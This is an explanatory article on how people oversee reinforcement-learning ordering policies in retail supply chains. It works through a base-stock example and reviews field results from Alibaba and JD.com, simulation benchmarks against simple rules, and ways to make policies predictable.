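# Human oversight of reinforcement-learning decisions in supply chain operations

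## What does a learned policy decide in a supply chain, and what is there to oversee?

Supply chain operations are the recurring decisions that move goods from suppliers to customers, such as how much of each product to order, which warehouse should hold it, and what a factory should make next. Companies have traditionally made these decisions with formulas and human judgement. The employees responsible are called planners here, including buyers and store managers who order stock. In recent years, some large retailers have given part of this work to reinforcement learning (RL). RL trains a decision rule, called a policy, by letting it act, usually in a simulator, and strengthening the choices that earn more reward over time. The trained policy turns the current situation into an action, such as an order quantity.

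The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper is about decisions on individuals, such as credit approvals and benefit claims, but the definition applies well enough to stock orders. It doesn't specify what the person should look at, which is the difficult part of overseeing an ordering policy.

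### One product, four days

In a simple example, a learned policy orders one product, or stock-keeping unit (SKU), for one warehouse. Every morning it chooses how many units to order, and they arrive two mornings later, a delay called the lead time. If the product is out of stock, customers buy elsewhere. Each unit left over at night costs 1, and each lost sale costs 9. The numbers are invented, except for the nine-to-one ratio, which comes from the simulated experiments in *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The mechanics follow the model that paper sets out for Alibaba's online store Tmall.

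| Day | On hand | In transit before ordering | Order placed | Demand | Lost sales | Left over | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Tuesday | 13 | 10 | 9 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 36 |
| Thursday | 9 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The state is whatever the policy receives as input. On Monday that is 12 units on hand and 10 in transit, plus any other signals the company supplies, such as a promotions calendar. The action is the order of 10 units. The reward is the number that training maximises. Here it is the cost with its sign reversed, which is −3 on Monday and −85 over the four days. Without the sign change, the same number is called a loss. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, uses a fuller reward, which is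 sales revenue minus the cost of buying the units, a penalty for each lost sale and a charge for each unit left over.

Tuesday's surge empties the shelf. The order rises to 13 on Wednesday morning, but those units don't arrive until Friday. Wednesday's stock depended on Monday's order of 10, which showed no sign of being wrong when it was placed. Ordering 14 on Monday would have prevented all four of Wednesday's lost sales and saved 36.

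Because of this delay, training has to score orders by their later results. A program replays past demand, lets the policy place orders in a simulated warehouse and adds up the results. Alibaba's preferred method learns to estimate the long-run cost of each possible order in each state, then shifts the policy towards orders with low estimated costs. Amazon's method doesn't need this estimate because its simulator is a chain of formulas that a computer can differentiate. The program directly calculates how a small change in the policy would affect the total reward, then adjusts the policy to increase that reward.

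### The base-stock rule

The orders in the table follow the base-stock rule, a classical formula that needs no learning and has a single number to set, the target level. The inventory position is the stock on hand plus the stock ordered but not yet received. If the position is below the target, the order is the difference; otherwise, there is no order. The target here is 32, so Monday's position of 22 leads to an order of 10, which anyone can check by subtraction.

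There is a standard way to set the target. Write b for the cost of a missed unit and h for the cost of a leftover one. An order placed today has to hold until the next one can arrive, which in the example means three days of demand. The target S is the level at which

P(three-day demand ≤ S) = b / (b + h) = 9 / 10.

The right target is 32 if three-day demand stays at or below 32 nine times in ten. From Monday to Wednesday, customers asked for 41 units. That might be the one time in ten when demand exceeds 32, or demand might have grown and left the target out of date. Four days of records aren't enough to tell which.

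A rule of this kind is optimal when customers wait for their goods, but not when they leave. *Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models* (2012) reports that nobody knows the optimal rule for that second case in general. In the example, if Tuesday's five disappointed customers had waited, the warehouse would have owed them five units, Wednesday's position would have been 14, and the rule would have ordered 18. Because they left, the position was 19 and the rule ordered 13. When sales are lost, a unit on the shelf and a unit two days away are no longer interchangeable, because only the first can be sold today, yet the rule adds them together. Lost sales are also the realistic case for retail. Maggiar and colleagues cite research in which only about 17% of customers would delay a purchase when a product was out of stock.

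The gap can grow with the lead time. According to *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (2021), ordering the same quantity every period, regardless of current stock, can beat the base-stock rule when lead times are long and a lost sale is only moderately expensive. Even so, *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) describes base-stock rules as still widely used where sales are lost, with the target tuned to keep the approximate cost down.

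### Why companies try RL

In principle, a computer could work out the best order for every situation in advance. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, explain why this exact approach becomes impractical. It requires the probability of every transition between states, and it has to go through every combination of state and action. If each stock figure can range from 0 to 50, a lead time of two days gives 2,601 combinations of stock on hand and in transit. A lead time of seven days gives nearly 900 billion, even without any demand signals. RL learns from samples instead and concentrates on the situations that come up in simulation.

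Maggiar and colleagues measured the gain from this on simulated products. With instant delivery, where the base-stock rule is optimal, their policy came within 0.5% of the best possible reward and learned the base-stock structure without being told to. With lost sales, it earned 0.79% more than the standard base-stock rule at a lead time of two periods and 5.68% more at seven. The rule had the advantage of using each product's true demand distribution, while the policy had only past demand. But the standard rule was a fairly weak benchmark. Against a refined version with a separate target for each part of the pipeline, the policy's gains fell to 0.29% and 3.79%. Demand in these tests also followed a stable pattern, which real demand often doesn't.

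The number of signals matters when demand changes. In one of Alibaba's tests, the state of a product included 190 figures, covering factors such as the supplier, the season, upcoming promotions and social media trends. The conventional approach forecasts demand from such data and then computes an order from the forecast, while an RL policy computes the order directly from the data. In the four-day example, if Tuesday's surge came from a promotion, a policy with a promotions calendar in its state could have ordered more on Monday.

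RL can be combined with the classical rule. Xie and colleagues use a neural network to set the target level, so the target can change with the signals, but they still calculate the order as the target minus the inventory position. This method is part of the policy that now replenishes all the products Alibaba sells on Tmall.

Varying lead times are a weaker argument for RL than they first appear. *SabreAgent* (2026), a paper on using language models to design ordering rules, includes test conditions in which an order takes one, two or three periods or never arrives, while the policy receives only a promised lead time of two. A learned policy could in principle allow for such variation if its simulator included it. Alibaba's training model uses fixed lead times, and Xie and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way may keep too little stock if actual lead times are highly random, though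 they report that it has worked in practice.

### Stockout rate and turnover time

The cost column in the table assumes a record of lost sales, which a real company doesn't have. Tuesday's sales record would show 13 units sold and an empty shelf, but not the five customers who left without buying. Putting a price on each lost sale is even harder than counting them. Alibaba therefore judges its policies by two measures that it can calculate from ordinary records.

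The stockout rate is the share of days that end with no stock left. Tuesday and Wednesday qualify, so the rate in the example is 50%. Turnover time measures how long stock sits, and is calculated as average stock divided by average daily sales. The warehouse ended the day with one unit on average and sold ten a day, which gives a turnover time of 0.1 days. That turnover time is very good, but the stockout rate is very poor. Ten more units in stock on Monday, with the same orders afterwards, would have reduced the stockout rate to zero but raised turnover time to about 0.43 days. Alibaba therefore trains its policy on a weighted combination of the two measures.

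Neither measure shows everything a planner would want to know. The stockout rate counts a day with one lost sale the same as a day with a hundred. It also counts a day when demand exactly matches the stock, even though no sale is lost.

RL has several uses in supply chains, of which replenishment is the best documented. Bloor and colleagues describe a learned scheduler that repeatedly decides what to run next in batch plants, which make products in separate runs. They also describe sets of policies in which each policy places orders for one part of a supply chain. Maggiar and colleagues train policies to split orders between a domestic and a foreign supplier and to decide when to remove excess stock. They cite work on a warehouse that serves several retailers, where the stock must also be divided among them. Another application is dispatch, which assigns vehicles or workers to jobs as the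 jobs come in. The same vocabulary applies to all of these uses. For a scheduler, the state might be the queue of jobs and the condition of the machines, and the action might be the choice of the next job.

### What makes these decisions hard to oversee

Alibaba's policy covers more than a million SKU-warehouse pairs. In the test data that Xie and colleagues describe, each product typically comes up for review every four or seven days. At that pace, a million pairs produce between 143,000 and 250,000 decisions a day, including decisions to order nothing. A planner who spent one minute on each decision would check 480 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take roughly 300 to 500 planners. Most of these decisions involve little money. Xie and colleagues assume an average inventory worth 5 billion RMB, or less than 5,000 RMB per pair.

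The results of an order also come late. If the lead time and the review period are both seven days, an order placed today arrives in a week and has to last another week, until the next order arrives. Its effect on stockouts and leftover stock therefore occurs entirely in the second week. By then demand has changed, the policy has placed another order, and it takes some work to trace a shortage back to the decision that caused it.

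Monday's order for 10 units poses another problem, because it was close to a normal day's demand and would have passed almost any check. The same problem can arise across whole supply chains. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which looks at how operations research can keep automated systems within bounds, points out that actions which make sense locally can produce unstable behaviour overall when there is delay and uncertainty. In the familiar bullwhip effect, a modest rise in shop sales leads the shop to order a bit extra, its supplier to order even more extra, and so on up the chain. Each order has a sensible justification, so someone who reviewed them one at a time might well approve them all.

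### Three forms of supervision

A person can supervise a running policy in several ways. Under approval before action, no decision takes effect until a person accepts it. Monday's order would wait in a queue until a planner approved it or overrode it, meaning changed or refused it. Under supervision by exception, the system acts alone unless it or a separate check flags a case for a person, for example any order above three times the usual size. Under supervision by goals and limits, people set objectives and bounds, such as a maximum stockout rate and a ceiling on total stock, and watch overall results instead of reviewing single decisions. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI use the terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, which correspond roughly to these forms.

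None of them would easily have caught Monday's order. A planner with the promotions calendar open might have raised it under approval before action, but a size check would have let it through, and a stockout limit would have reacted only after the shelf was empty. EDPS cautions that adding a person to the process does not by itself produce better outcomes. It also warns that a system may carry on with an unusual case, even when it registers high uncertainty, unless its designers built in a way to stop and refer the case. Supervision by exception therefore depends heavily on the quality of the flags. Approval can fail too, since a decision remains effectively automated if a person accepts the recommendation mainly because the system made it.

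### Choices people make before the first order

Much of the human influence over a policy comes earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) argues that people are part of RL from the start and divides a project into five phases. People choose a problem that suits the method; define the state, actions and reward; decide how the policy will learn, including whether to build a simulator and how accurate to make it; decide whether to deploy the policy; and maintain it afterwards. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), who include Taylor, use four phases (development, learning, evaluation and deployment). They put more weight than the 2023 paper on the loops between phases, because a poor evaluation can send a team back to redefine the problem. Both are position papers about RL in general and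 offer no measurements from supply chains, but the choices they list are easy to find in Alibaba's case.

Someone at Alibaba decided which figures go into the state. If the promotions calendar is missing, the policy can't learn to adjust Monday's order for a promotion on Tuesday. People also decide how the reward trades stockouts against turnover. Pricing a lost sale at 1 instead of 9 in the example would lower the target to the level that three-day demand exceeds half the time, making empty shelves routine.

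The simulator involves judgements that are easier to miss. Alibaba's version keeps lead times fixed and treats order quantities as continuous, although real orders come in whole units. For days when a product sold out, the company estimates what demand would have been by extrapolating from the time at which stock ran out, so a product that sold out at noon enters the training data with an estimate for the afternoon. If those estimates are too low, the policy learns to order too little of every product affected. An override corrects only one order, whereas a change to the state, the reward or the simulator can improve or worsen all of them.

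People revisit these choices after deployment. Alibaba aims to retrain its policy every month and a half on the most recent 90 days of data, so its staff can revise what goes into training about eight times a year. Between retrainings, the policy relies on what it learned from an earlier period. If conditions change so much that it faces situations unlike its training data (known as distribution shift), its orders become less trustworthy. Maggiar and colleagues found a mild version of this in simulations, where their policy sometimes ordered more when the warehouse already held more, for combinations of stock that seldom came up.

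## How well do learned policies perform in real operations?

Alibaba began using RL to order part of its product range in 2020. Products differed too much for the early system to handle the whole range with one policy, so engineers grouped similar products and trained a separate model for each group. The company cared most about availability for bestsellers but more about turnover for slow sellers. Suppliers also had different restocking frequencies, delivery times and minimum order sizes. What a model learned from bestsellers transferred poorly to slow sellers, which have little sales data of their own.

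Xie and colleagues report that the learned policies needed separate data preparation, networks and tuning for every group, which took a dedicated team of algorithm scientists. The conventional forecast-based method needed a team of engineers and one or two scientists. A large part of the range therefore stayed on the conventional method.

Alibaba's current policy is a single network for all products. The company rescales each product's data so that the network can learn jointly from items that sell 10 units a week and items that sell 10,000, and it builds base-stock logic into the orders. It piloted this version in July 2024 and extended it to most products in April 2025. By October 2025, it used the policy for everything it sells on Tmall from its own stock, which covers over 100,000 SKUs in about 20 main warehouses.

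### Alibaba's field results

The July 2024 pilot covered 10% of international SKUs, meaning products imported from foreign suppliers. Alibaba compared them with the other 90% using difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in the pilot group after the new policy started and subtracts the change in the other group, because whatever shortened turnover elsewhere presumably affected the pilot group too. Alibaba estimated that the policy reduced turnover time by 9.53 days and the stockout rate by 0.83%, presumably meaning percentage points.

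An improvement on both measures is good evidence that the policy did something useful, since improving one usually worsens the other. But Alibaba chose the pilot products because their inventory was in bad shape and had a lot of room to improve. Products that do badly in one period tend to do better in the next even if nobody changes anything, because part of their poor performance was bad luck. Difference-in-differences can't remove this effect, since it applies to the pilot group and not to the comparison group. The 9.53-day improvement is also weak evidence of how the policy would do on ordinary products. Xie and colleagues are open about the selection, but they give no margin of error. They also give no starting levels, so a reader can't tell whether 9.53 days was a tenth of the original turnover time or half of it.

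The April 2025 rollout gives a better idea of the typical gain. The policy took over all international SKUs and 87% of domestic ones, which left too few products on the old system for the same kind of comparison, so Alibaba simulated what the old system would have done that month, using the actual ordering intervals and delivery times. Turnover time was one day shorter than in the simulation for international products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. Among domestic products, the reduction ranged from 4.04 days for the fastest sellers to 0.64 days for the slowest.

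This design avoids the selection problem by covering nearly the whole range, and it holds the season and delivery delays constant. Its weakness is that it compares real results with simulated ones. If a product sold out under the new policy on a day when the old system would still have had stock, the simulation has to estimate the missed demand, and an error in that estimate makes the old system look better or worse than it was. Running the new policy through the same simulator would show whether the simulator reproduces the recorded results, but Xie and colleagues don't report such a check. They also don't report how often planners overrode either system, so the measured difference might include the effects of some human corrections.

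Part of the old system already used RL, and the rest used forecasts followed by optimisation, with a cruder search for domestic products than for international ones. Xie and colleagues partly attribute the larger domestic gain to this cruder search. The April figures therefore can't show how much RL itself contributed, because they compare a new RL policy with a mixture of older methods.

After the rollout, Alibaba compared average turnover time for international products in July and August 2025 with the same months of 2024 and found a fall of 20%. The comparison has no control group. Alibaba picked two months without major promotions to make the years more alike, but suppliers, product range and demand could all have changed in between. Some of the fall probably came from other changes, perhaps including improvements to the old system before April. If the policy shortened turnover by one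 day, as it did in April, it could account for a 20% fall only if these products had been turning over in about five days, which seems very short for a range in which the pilot products alone improved by 9.53 days. The comparison does offer some assurance about stability, since Alibaba retrained the policy during those two months and turnover didn't jump back up. The paper relies on the company's report that stockouts did not get noticeably worse.

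Three of the paper's seven authors work for Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group. The operational data are confidential, so nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the authors acknowledge most of the weaknesses above.

### What the gain is worth

Based on the April result, Alibaba estimated that the policy reduced stock by 350 million RMB, or 7% of an assumed average inventory of 5 billion RMB, and saved about 13.3 million RMB a year in the cost of capital. Columbia Business School, where one of the authors teaches, converts the stock reduction to about $50 million and the annual saving to about $1.8 million.

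Spread over a million SKU-warehouse pairs, the annual saving is about 13 RMB per pair. With one review every four or seven days, that is roughly 0.15 to 0.26 RMB per decision, or two to four US cents. The estimate leaves out other benefits, such as storage space and fewer clearance sales, and a single bad order can cost far more than the average gain. Still, paying planners to read every order would cost many times more than the saving.

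### A smaller trial at JD.com

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, describe a model that first learns to imitate reference orders computed by a conventional optimisation model and then improves on them through RL. JD.com, another large Chinese online retailer, tested it from 1 September to 1 October 2025 on 331 SKUs in three snack categories (3,899 SKU-warehouse pairs). Compared with the company's existing algorithm, turnover time fell by 5.27 days, the in-stock rate rose by 2.29% and holding costs fell by about 30%. The analysis again used difference-in-differences.

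A second company, using a different training method, also improved availability and turnover together, which is encouraging. But the trial was small, with fewer than 4,000 pairs compared with Alibaba's million, and it lasted a month, which is only long enough for a few rounds of ordering. Six of the paper's nine authors work at JD.com. The trial also compared the whole new system with the old algorithm, so it can't separate the effect of RL from that of the optimisation model that supplied the reference orders. A version that stopped after the imitation stage might have achieved much of the gain.

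### Simple rules as competitors

None of these field comparisons tested RL against a well-tuned simple rule. In simulations that did, RL has often performed no better than the rule.

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2018; final version 2022) reports the best-known early test. It used six lost-sales problems small enough for a computer to find the optimal policy, with average demand of five units and lead times of two to four periods. The RL policy's costs were 3.0% to 6.7% above the optimum, modestly better than the base-stock rule's 3.8% to 9.9%. A capped base-stock rule, which adds a maximum order size, did better than both, at 0.2% to 1.5%. That rule has two numbers to set, and a planner can check its orders with a calculator.

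RL also took much more effort to tune than the simple rules. Before training starts, people must choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far to adjust the policy after each batch of experience. Gijsbrechts and colleagues tried about 250 combinations for each problem. Including a similar set of problems with two suppliers, this took around 3,000 training runs at about 24 processor-hours each. The computing bill was only about $2,500, but tuning the simple rules took seconds or minutes. Some of the failed runs produced policies that never ordered anything, and others produced policies that let stock grow without limit.

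RL did better where the simple rules were weak. With lead times approaching ten periods, it beat all of them, including the capped rule. The researchers examined its orders and found that it alternated between four and five units, which kept its average order close to demand. They then wrote a simple rule that chose randomly between four and five in fixed proportions, and it performed as well as RL. In a network with one warehouse and ten shops, where good rules are scarce, RL reduced costs by about 9% and 12% in two test cases compared with fixed base-stock targets. A hand-designed learning method from 1997 had already saved about 10% on the same cases.

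The general conclusion was that RL can match the best simple rules and is most promising for problems that lack such a rule. The published abstract of *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* limits even this conclusion to stationary problems, in which the pattern of demand stays the same.

Training methods have improved since then, so an old result might underrate current ones. The more recent *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) tested about 30 methods in 22 simulated scenarios on two supply networks. It scored each method by its profit as a percentage of what a planner who knew future demand exactly would earn. All the methods in this table received information about the demand pattern in each scenario.

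| Method | Stable demand | Changing demand | Demand that shrinks after stockouts | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | 97% | 99% | 89% | 95% |
| Best RL policy overall | 74% | 77% | 71% | 75% |
| RL correction added to a base-stock rule | 87% | 68% | 73% | 73% |
| Base-stock rule adapted to networks | 88% | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| Weakest RL policy | −13% | 35% | 73% | 40% |

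Stochastic programming computes a plan over many possible demand paths and recomputes it every period. Its lead comes partly from using the average course of future demand, which no real company knows. Without that information, it fell to 66%.

The best RL policy beat the base-stock rule by three points overall, a small margin compared with the variation between scenarios. Its advantage came from scenarios with changing demand. When demand was stable, the simple rules scored between 83% and 88%, and no pure RL policy scored above 77%. The weakest RL policy lost money on average in these easy cases, even though it used a respected training method. Information about demand mattered about as much as the choice of method. Without that information, a rule that restocks to a set level once stock falls to a lower one scored 61%, compared with 58% for the RL correction.

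The benchmark puts RL at some disadvantage. Barati and Hu trained one policy per network and method and used it in every scenario without retraining, while the simple rules recalculated their targets for current conditions. Many of the policies also come from a single training run, so a poor score might reflect an unlucky run. Each scenario has one product with a handful of signals, whereas Alibaba's policy can learn from tens of thousands of products with far more signals each. RL should have the most to offer in a setting like Alibaba's, and the field results are consistent with this.

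More data doesn't remove the tuning problem, however. At Alibaba's scale, a single training trial takes about 24 hours, and in one internal test the company ran ten consecutive trials for each method. The test compared Alibaba's current training method with and without base-stock logic and related structure. After ten days, the share of days when products were out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher without the structure, and turnover time was 6.13 days longer. Much of the deployed policy's quality therefore depends on old inventory theory. Rawat (2026) also warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that RL algorithms can settle on an inferior policy without any diagnostic sign, so a supervisor can't count on the training process to reveal a bad result.

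### Keeping a simple rule in operation

A policy that has beaten last year's system may still be worse than a simple rule, and the planner can't tell from the policy's results alone. If stockouts rise in a difficult month, the planner needs to know whether any sensible method would have struggled or whether the policy is at fault. The practical way to find out is to run a simple rule permanently alongside the policy, using the same forecasts and products.

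A rule with a low stock target will always have higher turnover and more stockouts, so comparing it with a learned policy takes some care. One way is to set the rule's target so that both methods have the same stockout rate over a past period, then see which one holds less stock. The rule should also be a good one, such as a capped base-stock rule with an up-to-date forecast, because almost any policy will look good against a target that nobody has revised for a year. The gains that Maggiar and colleagues measured were smaller against a refined rule.

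Running the rule only on paper gives simulated results, which was also the weakness of Alibaba's April comparison. Letting the rule place real orders for a small, randomly chosen share of products is more reliable. Alibaba kept no such group when it fully deployed the policy in October 2025, so later assessments have to rely on simulation or comparisons between years. Keeping one would probably have cost little. If the savings are spread evenly across products and the rule does no worse than the old system, leaving 2% of products on the rule would give up about 270,000 RMB of the 13.3 million saved each year. In return, the company would know every month how much the policy was adding, and it would have a working method to fall back on if the policy failed.

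## Can planners predict what a learned policy will do?

Another advantage of a simple rule as a fallback is that planners know what it will do. If the target is 32 units and someone finds four forgotten units in the warehouse, the next order will be four units smaller. Planners can't calculate a learned policy's order this way, but they might still be able to say that it will fall, and by no more than four units, which is enough for many purposes. Predictability here means knowing the direction and rough size of the policy's response to a change before it acts.

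Predicting an order is different from explaining it afterwards, which means identifying the inputs that contributed to it. A planner could get a correct explanation every morning and still not know how tomorrow's order would change if a truck came late. Predictability is fairly easy to check, because anyone with access to the policy can change one input, hold the rest fixed and look at the new order. Holding the rest fixed matters because high stock often goes with weak recent sales in ordinary records, so a policy that orders less when stock is high might be responding to the sales.

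A planner who can predict the policy's responses can also recognise some faulty orders. For example, if an order rises from 50 to 60 units only because the warehouse found extra stock, something has almost certainly gone wrong, even though an order of 60 isn't suspicious in itself.

### How the best order responds to stock

With lost sales and a lead time, nobody has a general formula for the best order, but mathematicians have proved how it responds to stock. Maggiar and colleagues trace the result to papers from 1969 and 2008. Write q for the best order, L for the lead time in days, y₀ for stock on hand and yₖ for units due in k days. The slope ∂q/∂yₖ is the change in the order for each extra unit of that stock. Then

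−1 ≤ ∂q/∂y_(L−1) ≤ … ≤ ∂q/∂y₁ ≤ ∂q/∂y₀ ≤ 0.

One more unit anywhere in the system lowers the best order by between 0 and 1 unit, and the most recently ordered units have the largest effect. Suppose the best order on Monday is 10, with a lead time of two days. With four more units on the shelf, the best order would be between 6 and 10. If those four units were on Tuesday's truck instead, the best order would be in the same range, but no larger than in the first case. This is because a unit on the shelf might go to a customer who would otherwise have left with nothing, and so make no difference to the stock on Wednesday, when Monday's order arrives. A unit on Tuesday's truck has less time to be sold this way.

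The property allows a wide range of policies. At one end is the base-stock rule, which cuts the order by a full unit for each extra unit in stock. At the other end is ordering the same quantity every period, which can work well when lead times are long. Maggiar and colleagues saw a learned policy move toward constant orders when it could buy one product from a fast supplier and a slow one. As the slow supplier's lead time grew, the orders placed with it depended less and less on stock. A planner can therefore use the property to predict the direction of the response and a limit on its size, but not its exact size.

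For products that expire, the best order quantity responds more to changes in fresh stock than to changes in stock near its expiry date. In the simple case with instant delivery, a higher selling price raises the target stock level and a higher purchase cost lowers it, as long as demand stays the same.

The limit of one unit fails when each order carries a fixed cost, such as a delivery charge, because it is then cheaper to order less often and in larger amounts. The classical solution is the (s,S) rule, which orders nothing until the inventory position falls to s and then orders enough to reach S. In a simulation with instant delivery, Haines and Baisa (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand*, found that the best version of this rule had s = 15 and S = 30. At a position of 16 it orders nothing, and at 15 it orders 15 units, so one unit of stock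 changes the order by 15. More stock still never leads to a larger order. Case sizes have a similar effect, because a company that buys in boxes of 12 can only change an order by multiples of 12. A planner who expects small, smooth changes would mistake these jumps for faults.

### Stock levels the policy has rarely seen

With instant delivery, the policy that Maggiar and colleagues trained learned the base-stock pattern unaided. It did so even when trained on only three products, although the target levels were poor.

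However, the network learns the pattern only where it has experience. Training adjusts the policy using results from states that come up in the simulator. When demand is stable and the policy is reasonably good, stock stays within a small range, so the simulator rarely produces other stock levels. Outside that range, the order is whatever the network's fitted curve gives. This is why their policy sometimes ordered more when the warehouse held more. Violations were more frequent with a lead time of five periods, when the researchers looked at combinations that rarely occur in normal operation, such as some stock on hand and almost nothing on the way. They also appeared for some perishable products.

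Neural networks in general can be hard to predict outside the range of their training data. In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) trained ordinary networks from ten random starting points on noisy data from a relationship that only rises. Beyond the range of the data, the networks gave unpredictable results and could slope downward.

Such faults are hard to detect from average results, because a bad order in a state that never occurs costs nothing. But planners are most likely to be watching in rare states, such as when a failed promotion leaves a large surplus of stock or a supplier delivers the same order twice. Maggiar and colleagues also point out that the business teams who have to work with a policy will be reluctant to accept it if it violates simple expectations.

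### Alibaba's remapping

Alibaba deals with this by having the network output a target level instead of an order. Xie and colleagues then apply the base-stock rule:

order = max(target − inventory position, 0).

They make a further change to how the network sets the target. The network outputs five coefficients, and a fixed formula multiplies them by five demand features and adds up the results. Four of the features are recent demand, longer-run past demand, a near-term forecast and a longer-term forecast, and the fifth is a constant. Xie and colleagues call both changes policy regularizations. With invented numbers, the calculation for Monday's order might look like this:

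| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent demand per day | 11 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Longer-run demand per day | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Near-term forecast per day | 12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Longer-term forecast per day | 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Constant | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Target | | | 32.0 |

Monday's inventory position is 22, so the order is 10. If the coefficients stay the same, a planner can predict much of what the policy will do. Four more units in stock would reduce the order to 6. A promotion that raised the near-term forecast from 12 to 17 would add 8 to the target, for an order of 18. The same coefficients would also suit a product that sells a hundred times as much, with a target of about 3,170. That helps a single network handle both slow sellers and bestsellers.

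But the coefficients can change whenever stock changes, because the network also receives the stock levels as inputs. Suppose one more unit in stock leads it to raise the near-term forecast's coefficient from 1.6 to 1.8. The target rises to 34.4, the inventory position is now 23, and the order is 11.4. The extra unit in stock has increased the order by 1.4 units, which the formula seemed to rule out. In general, each extra unit in stock changes the order by the change in the target minus one. The order therefore stays within the proven range only if the target rises by between 0 and 1 unit for each extra unit in stock, and the formula doesn't guarantee this. The formula also allows negative coefficients, so a higher forecast could in principle lower the order.

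Xie and colleagues write that the network can "in principle learn to undo these mappings". They seem to have changed their position while revising the paper. In a November 2025 draft, they described their method, in contrast to penalties, as a direct restriction on the available policies. In the final version, they state that it doesn't restrict which policies the network can represent. Rawat makes the same point, but also describes the result as a policy that operators can read. Planners can read the target, which is much more familiar to them than a network's raw output, but they can't tell from today's target how it will move tomorrow.

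The remapping is still useful because it makes a policy tend to order less when there is more stock. An ordinary network has to learn this from experience, but a remapped one starts with it and loses it only by learning a particular pattern of targets. The difference should be greatest at extreme stock levels. With 3,000 units in the warehouse, a remapped policy orders nothing unless its target exceeds 3,000, whereas an ordinary network might order almost any amount.

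A company could guarantee how orders respond to stock by leaving stock levels out of the network's inputs. The target then wouldn't depend on stock, so each extra unit of stock would lower the order by exactly one until the order reached zero. Maggiar and colleagues discuss this option for instant delivery, where it improves performance, but warn that such a tailored design can become obsolete after small changes to the operation. With lost sales and a lead time, it would rule out policies that lower the order by less than one unit for each extra unit of stock, including some of the best ones.

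A cap on the target is less restrictive. In their simulations, Xie and colleagues limited the target to 100 units, so the network can never order when the inventory position is above 100. They don't say whether the deployed policy has a similar cap.

### What the remapping did for performance

Alibaba trained the policies on data from July to September 2024 and tested them offline on 5,000 products from February to April 2025. The table shows how each version differs from the combination Alibaba chose, with positive numbers being worse. The last column combines both measures into days of turnover, using the weights from training, which treated one percentage point of stockouts as equivalent to about two days.

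| Training method | Added structure | Stockout rate (points) | Turnover time (days) | Combined (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's | None | +10.10 | +6.13 | +26 |
| Alibaba's | Base-stock form | +6.03 | +6.46 | +19 |
| Alibaba's | Demand coefficients | +4.41 | −0.41 | +8 |
| Alibaba's | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon's | None | +2.10 | −1.25 | +3 |
| Amazon's | Base-stock form | +2.18 | −2.81 | +2 |
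| Amazon's | Demand coefficients | +1.74 | +3.80 | +7 |
| Amazon's | Both | +1.91 | +0.23 | +4 |

With Alibaba's training method, both changes helped, and the demand coefficients helped more than the base-stock form. With Amazon's method, the changes made little difference, and the version with both did slightly worse than the version with neither. The benefit seems to depend heavily on how a company trains its policy. Each version had only ten trials, so luck could explain some of the smaller differences.

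Part of the benefit was easier tuning. In one simulation, Alibaba's method overtook Amazon's only after 17 hyperparameter settings had been tried, compared with 11 when it used the base-stock form. For another common RL method, the number fell from 32 to 7. Xie and colleagues found that the base-stock form kept stock within a narrower range during training, so the network trained on each situation more often and learned faster. This might both help and hurt predictability, since the network also trains less on unusual stock levels.

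None of these figures measures predictability directly. A direct measure would count how often the order rises when stock rises and everything else stays the same. Xie and colleagues don't report that count for either the offline test or the policy in use.

### Amazon's structural penalty

Maggiar and colleagues leave the network's output alone and change the reward. During training, the program calculates the slope of the order at each state the policy visits. This costs little, because the software already computes slopes of this kind in order to train the network. It then subtracts a penalty from the reward for each property that the slope violates:

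penalty = λ · max(0, g)².

Here g measures the size of the violation and λ sets how heavily to penalize it. The requirement that more stock shouldn't raise the order gives g = ∂q/∂y, and the requirement that one more unit of stock shouldn't lower the order by more than one unit gives g = −1 − ∂q/∂y. These signs follow from the inequality in the paper's discussion of theory. The formulas printed with the penalty have the signs reversed, which must be a slip, because no slope could meet both of the resulting conditions, at least 0 and at most −1.

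Suppose a policy orders 60 units when 200 are on hand and 63 when 210 are on hand. The slope is 3/10 = 0.3, so g is 0.3 for the first requirement and −1.3 for the second. Only the first is positive, so the penalty is λ × 0.3² = 0.09λ. If the order had fallen from 60 to 53, the slope would be −0.7, with no penalty. A third requirement, that recent orders should have the larger effect, works the same way but compares two slopes.

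The researchers tried values of λ between 100 and 1,000,000. At the lowest value, the penalty for the violation in the example is 9, which is small compared with the average reward of roughly 4,300 to 4,400 per period in these simulations. At the highest value, the penalty is 90,000, so the reward very strongly favors avoiding the violation.

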